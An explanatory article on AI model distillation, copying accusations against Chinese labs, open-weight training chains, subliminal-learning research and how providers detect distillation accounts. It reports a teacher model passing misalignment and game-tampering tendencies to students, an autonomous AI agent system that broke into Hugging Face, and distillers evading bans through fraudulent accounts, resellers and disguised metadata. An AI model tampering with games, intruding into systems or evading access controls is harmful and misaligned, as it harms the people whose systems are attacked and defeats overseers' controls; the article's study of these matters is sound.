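# Distillation and provenance disputes between AI labs, and the part open-weight models play in them

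## Distillation, open weights and what a copying allegation asserts

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities, usually for much less than it would cost to build them from raw data. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into small ones that are cheap to run. But since January 2025, American companies have accused Chinese rivals of distilling American models without permission. The accused companies mostly publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, so these disputes tend to become arguments about open models as well.

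Distillation is older than chatbots. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) traces it to 2006 work by Buciluă and colleagues, who trained a small model on data produced by a large one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, gave the technique its name and standard formulation. A conference rejected the paper, according to Quanta Magazine.

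### With full access to the teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities. If three candidate tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities at $T=1$ are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At $T=2$ they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order stays the same, but the two less likely tokens now have enough probability for a student model to learn from them.

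The probabilities of the runners-up carry information that a plain label lacks. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good image classifier gives "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". A student trained on both probabilities learns something about which classes the teacher treats as similar.

To distil a language model this way, engineers run teacher and student over the same text and compare their probabilities at every position. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Averaged over a text of $L$ tokens, as in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), the loss that training pushes down is

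$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{i} p^{\text{teacher}}_{k,i}(T)\,\log\frac{p^{\text{teacher}}_{k,i}(T)}{p^{\text{student}}_{k,i}(T)}$$

where $k$ counts positions and $i$ runs over the vocabulary. Engineers often add the ordinary loss on the correct text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the combination as $\alpha T^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. The factor $T^2$ is there because softening the probabilities shrinks the training signal by about that much.

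The original experiments show how much a small network can learn from a large network's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits, and a small one that made 146. When they also trained the small one to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then trained a student the same way, but without any 3s in its training examples. After they adjusted one number, the student's learned bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

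How far to soften is less settled for language models, and most teams leave $T$ at 1. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tried values from 0.5 to 10 and found 1 best for students of every size. Its explanation is that language already allows many good continuations, which the teacher's unaltered probabilities record. By contrast, Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, found that tuning the temperature raised a small GPT-2 student's average score from 19.7 to 25.5 when they measured how much its answers to instructions overlapped with reference answers. The two papers used different measures, and Luong and Chen tested only fairly small, old models.

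Full access also lets engineers train a student to match the teacher's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Swift and Psounis did this with a student half the size of its teacher, which averaged 0.436 across nine benchmarks, compared with 0.423 for matching the output probabilities alone.

### With text alone

A customer of a closed model sends a prompt to the maker's servers and gets text back. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SODA* that anyone distilling GPT-5 or Claude cannot access the model's parameters, internal states or token scores. Without the teacher's probabilities, they cannot compute the KL loss above. As Song and Zheng (2026) define it in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, that loss also assumes that teacher and student share a vocabulary, but different companies' models usually split text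 into tokens differently.

The distiller can still collect prompts $x$ and the teacher's answers $y$, and train the student to predict each answer token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p^{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Developers use this loss to train on any text, and the training code looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

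If the teacher's answers are random draws from its own probabilities, then over enough draws the text loss pulls the student towards the same target as the KL loss at $T=1$, but with much less information per token. In the three-candidate example, a student with full access receives all three probabilities at once, while a student with text alone sees one token per draw, and sees the third candidate only about once in 63 draws. More answers can make up for some of this, which is one reason a distiller would want a great many.

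Another weakness of plain imitation is that the student sees only good answers, so it never learns which of its own habits to drop, and its early mistakes compound over a long answer. Chen and colleagues found a remedy that needs few resources and no probabilities. They paired each GPT-5 answer with the student's own attempt at the same prompt and trained the student to prefer GPT-5's answer. This matched or beat a method that needs far more resources in 15 of 16 comparisons.

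### Grading, task-writing and reasoning traces

The meaning of "distillation" has broadened since 2015. It now also covers using a strong model as a judge, according to the legal commentator Sokhansanj in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the scores from a reward model determine which attempts to reinforce. A rival's model can provide those scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accounts the company traced to DeepSeek had its model Claude grade answers against a rubric. A student model trained on such scores may never receive any text from the teacher model.

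A teacher can also write the tasks. Reinforcement learning consumes them by the tens of thousands, and composing good ones by hand is slow.

Reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working through a problem, are the most prized material for distillation. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zurich cited in eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* (2026), compares training on them to learning mathematics from a book with worked solutions rather than one with only the answers. A trace can be useful in this way even if it doesn't faithfully record what the model computed. Makers of closed models usually hide or summarise traces. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lists ways around this, such as asking the model to write out its steps or to criticise and improve a trace that the customer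 supplies.

Distillation has so many uses that it can be hard to say whether a given model counts as distilled. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, describes a hard case in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A developer uses a GPT model to produce a small batch of examples, trains a specialised model on them to turn PDFs into clean text, runs that model over a huge number of documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the resulting text. Lambert leaves open whether the last model is distilled from GPT. "Indirect distillation" is a convenient label for training a model on the outputs of a second model that itself learned from a third.

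### Open, closed, derived and distilled

People can use a closed model only through its maker's service, and its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay private. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, but the licence may still restrict commercial use or redistribution. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its training code and enough information about the training data for others to build an equivalent model, and its licence allows any use. Journalists and companies often use the terms "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably.

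In a dispute about copying, published weights let outsiders examine a model, but only published training data show directly what it was trained on. Nvidia, unusually, releases the data from the later stages of training, so Lambert can state that its latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models.

Whether a model is open doesn't show how its maker trained it. Engine's *AI Essentials* describes distillation as a training technique and open source as a way of distributing software, and notes that developers of both open and closed models distil. Openness does make a model more useful as a teacher, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its token probabilities and so use the full-access method.

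A derived model starts from another model's weights and changes them, for instance by further training. A model that is only distilled has its own weights and has learned from the other model's outputs. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew this distinction in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), saying that distillation cannot take a model wholesale. Someone who steals the weights has all of the model's abilities at once, while a distiller has training data and still needs the rest of a training process.

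A model can be built from one model's weights and trained on another's outputs. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* describes one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and has reasoning abilities distilled from DeepSeek's much larger R1. DeepSeek included both Llama and R1 in the model's name.

### Permission, disguise and scale

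Distillation is legitimate in itself. Google distils its quick, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner told the senators. DistilBERT, a smaller model distilled from Google's BERT in 2019, ran about 60% faster and kept roughly 97% of BERT's performance. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" in the same post where it accuses three companies of abusing it. Companies also distil other companies' models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

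The law does not forbid the technique either. Sokhansanj argues that a distiller does not break into a system or copy weights or code, and that the clearest legal risk comes from getting around access controls, for example by using false accounts after a ban. The parties argue about whether the distiller had permission, since the big closed services' terms generally bar using outputs to build competing models. They also argue about whether the distiller disguised its activity and about the scale of the distillation.

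The Frontier Model Forum uses "authorized distillation" for work inside one company or under a permissive open licence. It calls all other distillation "adversarial distillation" and describes it as often covert. It concedes that every collection method it lists also has innocent uses, so a single prompt is seldom enough to identify adversarial distillation. Lambert dislikes the related phrase "distillation attack". Lambert thinks the offence is the hacking, jailbreaking (tricking a model past its restrictions) or false identity, and that the phrase will harm the reputation of a technique that academics and small companies depend on.

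### Four separate assertions

"They distilled our model" sounds like one claim. It can contain four, and each needs its own evidence:

- Access: the accused organisation used the service, under its own name or through accounts that somebody else opened.
- Collection: it gathered the answers in bulk and kept them.
- Training use: it trained a model on what it had gathered.
- Contribution: that training gave the model abilities it would otherwise have lacked.

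Larch and Dunlin are two invented companies. Larch sells access to a closed model, and Dunlin publishes an open-weight one. In March, sixty accounts send Larch 300,000 programming problems. Payment records link the accounts to Dunlin, whose engineers admit that they ran them and saved every answer. In June, Dunlin releases a model that programs far better than its last one.

The claims of access and collection are true here. Training use is unproven, because the engineers may have wanted the answers only to compare the two models, or may have thrown them out after a trial. Larch's logs end when an answer leaves its servers, so to prove training use Larch would need Dunlin's training records or some trace in the June model. Contribution is also unproven, and even a leaked file showing the answers in the training data would not prove it. Dunlin also doubled its computing budget that spring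 and bought a large collection of human-written code, and these could explain the model's performance. To find out what Larch's answers contributed, someone would have to train the June model again without them and see how much worse it got.

The allegation that started the current dispute had much the same gaps. In late January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 shook the stock market, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, went further and spoke of "substantial evidence". The details made public concerned access and collection. According to DatacenterDynamics' summary of a Bloomberg report, Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leave through OpenAI developer accounts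 in late 2024, and Microsoft believed the accounts were affiliated with DeepSeek. OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence.

The accusations of 2026 named more companies. In February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek again, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic added Alibaba in June, according to Gizmodo's *What Is AI Model Distillation?*. By August, a White House official had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build its Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies. These accusations included more detail about accounts and traffic than earlier ones. Toner testified in April that public information does not make clear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, though she thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions on the accused companies, also concedes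 that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any one of them.

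## How a third party's open model comes between two labs

In late September 2026, OpenAI joined Anthropic in accusing Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, of distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Moonshot is also a source of training data for others, because Kimi's weights are open and other developers can train on Kimi's outputs. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models while the dispute goes on. If Moonshot did learn from Claude, some of what it learned may have come back to the United States in Kimi's outputs.

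### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

The clearest example is Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on July 15, 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for any one token. The company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then began post-training, the stage that turns a general predictor into an assistant, by fine-tuning Inkling on example answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes these examples as "synthetic data generated by open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". This step took a small fraction of the computing, most of which went to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

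Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, made a similar point about distillation in general. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, he said that distillation is common, takes up a small part of training and causes more concern than it should.

The share of computing spent on Kimi's examples is a poor measure of what they contributed. Fine-tuning on finished answers takes little computing, but it can matter a good deal because reinforcement learning can only strengthen things that a model already does at least occasionally. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling's reasoning scores kept climbing throughout reinforcement learning, which suggests that much of its ability came from that stage. Only retraining Inkling without Kimi's examples would show how much they contributed.

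Inkling is linked to Claude only if Moonshot trained K2.5 itself on Claude's outputs. The White House official's accusation, which Moonshot denies, is about a later model, Kimi K3.

### What can pass along a chain

Some traits would pass from one model to another in an obvious way. If Kimi had learned from Claude how to track down a bug, its answers would show the method, and a student model could learn it from them. Mistakes and turns of phrase can spread this way too, but later training can gradually remove them. During reinforcement learning, Inkling's reasoning traces grew terser and dropped much of their grammar, although nobody had rewarded that directly. Any early resemblance to Kimi's traces may now be hard to see.

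A developer can filter out what is visible in the text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them, and called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it:

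1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) telling it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything else or has the wrong format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. This is the student, and it never sees the prompt about owls.
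5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a copy that had no such prompt.

The student tends to name the teacher's animal more often than the control does. Cloud's team found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. They also used code and reasoning traces instead of numbers. In one experiment the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, this teacher's student also gave misaligned answers, even though the researchers had filtered the reasoning traces, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

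Van der Weijden and colleagues had each teacher write 30,000 sets of numbers and kept 10,000 for training. They confirmed the effect for animals in Qwen, then found it was stronger for politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. For elephants, dogs and tigers, however, the effect reversed, and Qwen students were less likely than the control to name the animal their teacher favoured.

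Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected, in comments to Scientific American, that the filters had missed meaningful references to the traits. Cloud's team accepted that this was possible but said the effect appeared even without such references. The reproduction gives their answer some support. In it, a simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A company that screened training data this way would have found almost nothing to remove.

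### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect. In simplified form, let teacher and student both begin with weights $\theta_0$, and let a small change $\Delta_T$ to the teacher's weights give it the trait. On any input, that change shifts the teacher's output by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is a matrix that records how the output responds to each weight. When engineers train the student to close this gap, using squared error and a small learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by

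$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input. A student that learns to copy the teacher's numbers therefore moves towards the change that made the teacher love owls, or stays where it is. The argument depends on both models having the same $J$. A student that starts from different weights has a different $J$, so the overlap can be positive, negative or close to zero.

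In early experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud told IBM that developers need to worry about such transfer in only a limited number of settings, because the teacher and student must come from the same base model.

Work from 2026 has weakened that rule without overturning it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small open models whose makers had varied one factor at a time, such as the random starting weights or the order of the training data. Pythia and OLMo, in the table below, are two such families. They counted the students that ended up preferring the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much the preference had risen in those students.

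| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

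The effect between unrelated models is real but small. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, and chance would rarely have produced more than 229. The median effect excludes the large majority of students, which did not beat the controls.

Other teams report different results on whether training on number sequences can pass a preference from one model family to another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a little. Its team trained two students on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The other student, built on Meta's Llama, did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.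 The team ran each setting only once, but smaller runs showed the same gap. An effect of a few percent is easy to miss with less data, so the two papers' findings may not differ much.

Traits seem to pass between model families more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits crossed between families through filtered natural-language text. This matters for distillation between companies, which rarely train on lists of random numbers. But a filter can more easily miss signs of a trait in prose, so it is harder to be sure that such a transfer is subliminal at all.

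How the developer trains the student also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to a model's weights and leaving the weights themselves unchanged. In their tests, the effect peaked with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so Nief and colleagues' title is too strong, but they do show that the effect is fragile.

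A teacher model can pass on more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used teachers and students built on the same Qwen base. They fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. They also trained students on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Those students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training.

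In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary skill that no model could have learned elsewhere. A student trained on the text of the teacher's unrelated answers learned the format of the task but explained none of the variation in the outputs, while one trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens explained 38%. Open weights expose those probabilities, so an open model in the middle of a chain could pass on more to its student than a closed teacher that returns only text.

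The results suggest that hidden traits would mostly fade along a chain such as Claude to Kimi to Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling from scratch, so Inkling does not share Kimi's starting weights, and nothing public suggests that Kimi shares Claude's. Both links are therefore of the weak kind, and a trait would have to survive both of them. This is an inference, because each of the experiments above measured only a single link. However, *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) finds that larger training sets can bring out hidden traits, though less cleanly when the two models come from different families. Kimi's own hidden traits would pass more easily into a model built on its weights, such as Cursor's Composer 2, if the developer also trained that model on Kimi's answers.

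So if anything in Inkling came from Claude, it was most likely ordinary, visible material such as worked solutions and ways of laying out an answer, which is also what a distiller wants.

### Who answers for a chain

If Moonshot did train K2.5 on Claude's answers, Anthropic's logs might show Moonshot's accounts, but they would contain nothing about Thinking Machines, which needed no access to Claude. Thinking Machines could examine K2.5's weights, but it would have had to rely on Moonshot's account of where the model's abilities came from.

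Thinking Machines could at least have known of the dispute. Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot five months before Inkling's release, although Thinking Machines may have generated its examples before the accusation. It is hard to say what the company should have done with this information. The accusation did not prove that K2.5 contained anything of Claude's, and if nobody were allowed to train on an accused company's models, any lab could block the use of a rival's open model by making an allegation.

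Only Moonshot would have collected Claude's answers, and it would know whether it had. Thinking Machines would have gained from them, perhaps very slightly and without knowing. Anthropic would find it difficult to prove even that gain, because it would have to show that Moonshot used Claude's answers to train K2.5, that they changed the answers K2.5 later gave, and that those answers improved Inkling. If Anthropic could not prove all three, its case against Inkling would fail, even if its case against Moonshot were sound.

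Records also become less complete along the chain. Thinking Machines was unusually open in naming K2.5 in its announcement, but the word "including" implies other teachers that it did not name. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions only public, third-party and synthetic data, so a developer who read only the card would not learn of Kimi's part. The chain may well grow longer, since the announcement recommends the smaller Inkling-Small for uses that include generating synthetic data for other models.

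Cloud and colleagues concluded from their experiments that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data" as well as behaviour (quoted in Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*). At present that would depend on each developer in a chain publishing what it used.

### Open models as stand-ins

An open model can also come between two labs when researchers study it to learn about a closed one. Much of the work on subliminal learning takes this approach. Nief and colleagues used Qwen and Google's open Gemma because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Van der Weijden and colleagues had to use open models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning that Cloud's team had used. A company could likewise study a competitor's closed model through an open one it believes to be similar, perhaps because of rumours that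 one was distilled from the other.

Experiments on an open model can show that an effect is possible, but they are a poor guide to how strong it is in a closed model. Hidden traits pass between copies of Qwen and between copies of Gemma, so the makers of closed models have good reason to test their own. But when Van der Weijden and colleagues ran the same experiments on Ministral, an open model from Europe, they found almost nothing. Anyone using Ministral as a stand-in for GPT-4.1 would have concluded that the effect barely exists, even though Cloud's team had found it reliably in GPT-4.1 itself. According to the reproduction, differences between the models may explain why its results differ from the original ones.

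A closed service also has parts that the stand-in lacks, such as a system prompt that outsiders may never see. Small changes to that prompt can affect results a great deal. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. In another, replacing Qwen's name and maker in the prompt with Claude and Anthropic, for both training and testing, raised the figure from 20.8% to 65.6%.

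An open model distilled from a closed one is a somewhat better guide to it, for the kinds of question on which the distiller trained it. On other questions, the two models' answers can diverge. Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar divergence when they tried to reproduce their student's skill at predicting the random network with a cruder method, which added one fixed set of numbers to the original model's internal activations. On inputs like those in the teacher's training data, the cruder method explained 39% of the variation and the student explained 38%. On inputs outside that range, the figures were 11% and 29%. A researcher who had tested only familiar inputs would have concluded that the two performed equally well. Inferring a closed model's internal workings from a distilled model is even riskier, because a student can learn to give the same answers by other means.

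Inferring a closed model's behavior from an open model is much safer when the closed product is built on known open weights, although later training may have changed it. It is also safer when the researcher uses the open model only to form a hypothesis, for instance that a certain kind of prompt makes the model fail, and then tries that prompt on the closed model. The closed model's answer is then the evidence, so the resemblance between the two models hardly matters. But a researcher can't use the open model as a stand-in to help prove that it was copied from the closed one, because that would assume the resemblance in dispute.

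### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets, used one lab's open model to examine what another lab's models had done. Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, not a rival lab investigating a competitor's product.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an attack run from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent system. The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran commands on one of the company's servers, then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events.

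Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial AI models, using their makers' services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own hardware. With GLM's help, the team reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days.

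Because Hugging Face ran the model locally, no outside provider's filter could block the investigators from analyzing the attack data, and neither that data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. Sending live passwords to another firm during a break-in would have been a risk in itself. Z.ai did not receive the data, so Hugging Face could use a Chinese company's model without trusting that company with the log. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, and advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before they need one.

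The investigators had a detailed log of thousands of actions, but neither the attacking model's weights nor any way to query it. The log was not enough to identify the model, and Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it when it published its account. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

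No documented case has surfaced of a lab pointing a third party's open-weight model at a competitor's product.

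## What a provider's own records show

Hugging Face's investigators could not tell from thousands of logged actions whose model had attacked them. A company that sells access to a closed model has more evidence, because the people it investigates are its customers. For each request, it can record the prompt, answer, time, account, payment method and network address. Anthropic bases its public accusations on records like these. OpenAI probably does too, though it has explained much less.

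### Linking accounts to one another

Anthropic has published an approximate version of one prompt in which distillers told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations on it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

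Distillers send repetitive prompts because a student model needs many examples of each kind of task, and the easiest way to get them is to write one set of instructions and attach a different problem each time. A provider can look for this by removing the part that changes and counting how often the rest recurs. But honest customers use templates too. A bank that wants Claude to sort a million complaints will send the same instructions a million times. The bank has no reason, though, to spread the job over hundreds of accounts in different names, so the provider also looks for signs that separate accounts are connected.

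Anthropic found several such signs among the accounts it traced to DeepSeek: shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It thought the operators were load balancing, spreading requests across accounts to get answers faster and avoid notice. Accounts can be active at similar hours without any coordination, because office workers in one city start and stop at about the same time. But if a hundred accounts pause and resume within the same second, a single program is probably running them.

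Distillers' accounts are rare, so a provider needs several signs to identify them reliably. Suppose Larch, the invented seller of a closed model, has 5 million accounts, and a distiller controls 20,000 of them. Larch's test for suspicious prompts catches 90% of the distiller's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 18,000 of the distiller's accounts and 49,800 innocent ones, so only 27% of the flagged accounts are the distiller's. Larch then checks for payment cards shared by many accounts, and finds them on half of the distiller's accounts and 0.5% of the others. If the two tests' errors are independent, both tests flag 9,000 of the distiller's accounts and 249 innocent ones. Requiring both signs raises the distiller's share of flagged accounts to 97%, but misses 11,000 of the distiller's accounts.

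### Resellers

The two tests' errors may not be independent, because many suspicious accounts belong to resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Chinese buyers go through businesses that open accounts elsewhere and resell the access. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes this gray market of "transfer stations". One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

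A reseller's customers may all share its payment cards and network addresses, so a match can identify the reseller without identifying the lab that bought the access. If half of Larch's 49,800 wrongly flagged accounts belonged to resellers, those accounts could fail the payment test as often as the distiller's do, and the distiller's share would then stay at 27%.

A provider can name the lab only if some identifying detail came through the reseller intact. Anthropic relied heavily on request metadata, the information that travels with a prompt apart from its text, but has not published which details it used. The American agencies report that some intermediaries disguise users' metadata automatically, so the identifying details may be ones that somebody forgot to remove. A sender can also falsify some kinds of metadata, so one matching detail is much weaker evidence than several that agree.

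AI tools now let people with few skills run complex operations, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes that a campaign's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. That passage is about hacking, but the reasoning also applies to anyone who automates thousands of accounts.

In some of the February cases, Anthropic also had reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services. Such a report is valuable if the other company reached its conclusion independently. If the company had searched for addresses that Anthropic supplied, a match would confirm only that the same reseller used both services.

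### Three labs and 16 million exchanges

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it was highly confident in all three attributions but gave somewhat different grounds for each.

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges, or about 1% of the total. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the campaign to specific researchers at the lab. A hundred engineers sending 1,500 requests each would produce as much traffic in ordinary work, so the case that this was distillation depends on what the accounts asked for. They had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which developers also do to test a model. They also asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions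 about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the alternatives to train its own models to steer away from such subjects, and it is difficult to see another use for them.

Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, covering coding, data analysis, computer vision and software tool use. They came from hundreds of accounts of various types and by several routes, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. In a later phase, the operators tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but does not give enough detail to show how strong the match was. It would mean little if it rested on one common name, but would be close to conclusive if it included several people's work addresses.

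MiniMax's campaign was the largest, at over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and tool coordination. Anthropic again cited metadata, along with signs in the infrastructure, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. The timing is weak evidence by itself because AI companies release models so often that some overlap is likely.

Anthropic detected an ongoing campaign that it attributes to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. A company collecting training data would want the better answers immediately, but so would a reseller's ordinary customers. The switch is therefore evidence against MiniMax only if Anthropic can rule out those customers. The campaign's 13 million exchanges are far more than MiniMax is likely to have needed just to test Claude.

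Anthropic says it observed the whole process, from generating the data to launching the model. It could see the requests on its own servers, and the launch was public, but any training in between took place on MiniMax's computers, where Anthropic couldn't observe it. The records support the claim that MiniMax accessed Anthropic's model and collected its outputs. They also make it likely that MiniMax trained on those outputs, because few other purposes would justify the expense.

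Anthropic's post attributes the Chinese labs' rapid progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. This may be true, but the count of requests in Anthropic's logs cannot establish how much those capabilities contributed. Anthropic uses the claim to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it has long supported.

Just Security reports that OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had developed code to access American models.

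### Alibaba and the September report

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of the "largest known distillation attack" on Anthropic's models. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, gives the dates as April 22 to June 5. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reports that 25,000 fraudulent accounts had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over those six weeks. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that with so much traffic "the goal was clearly replication".

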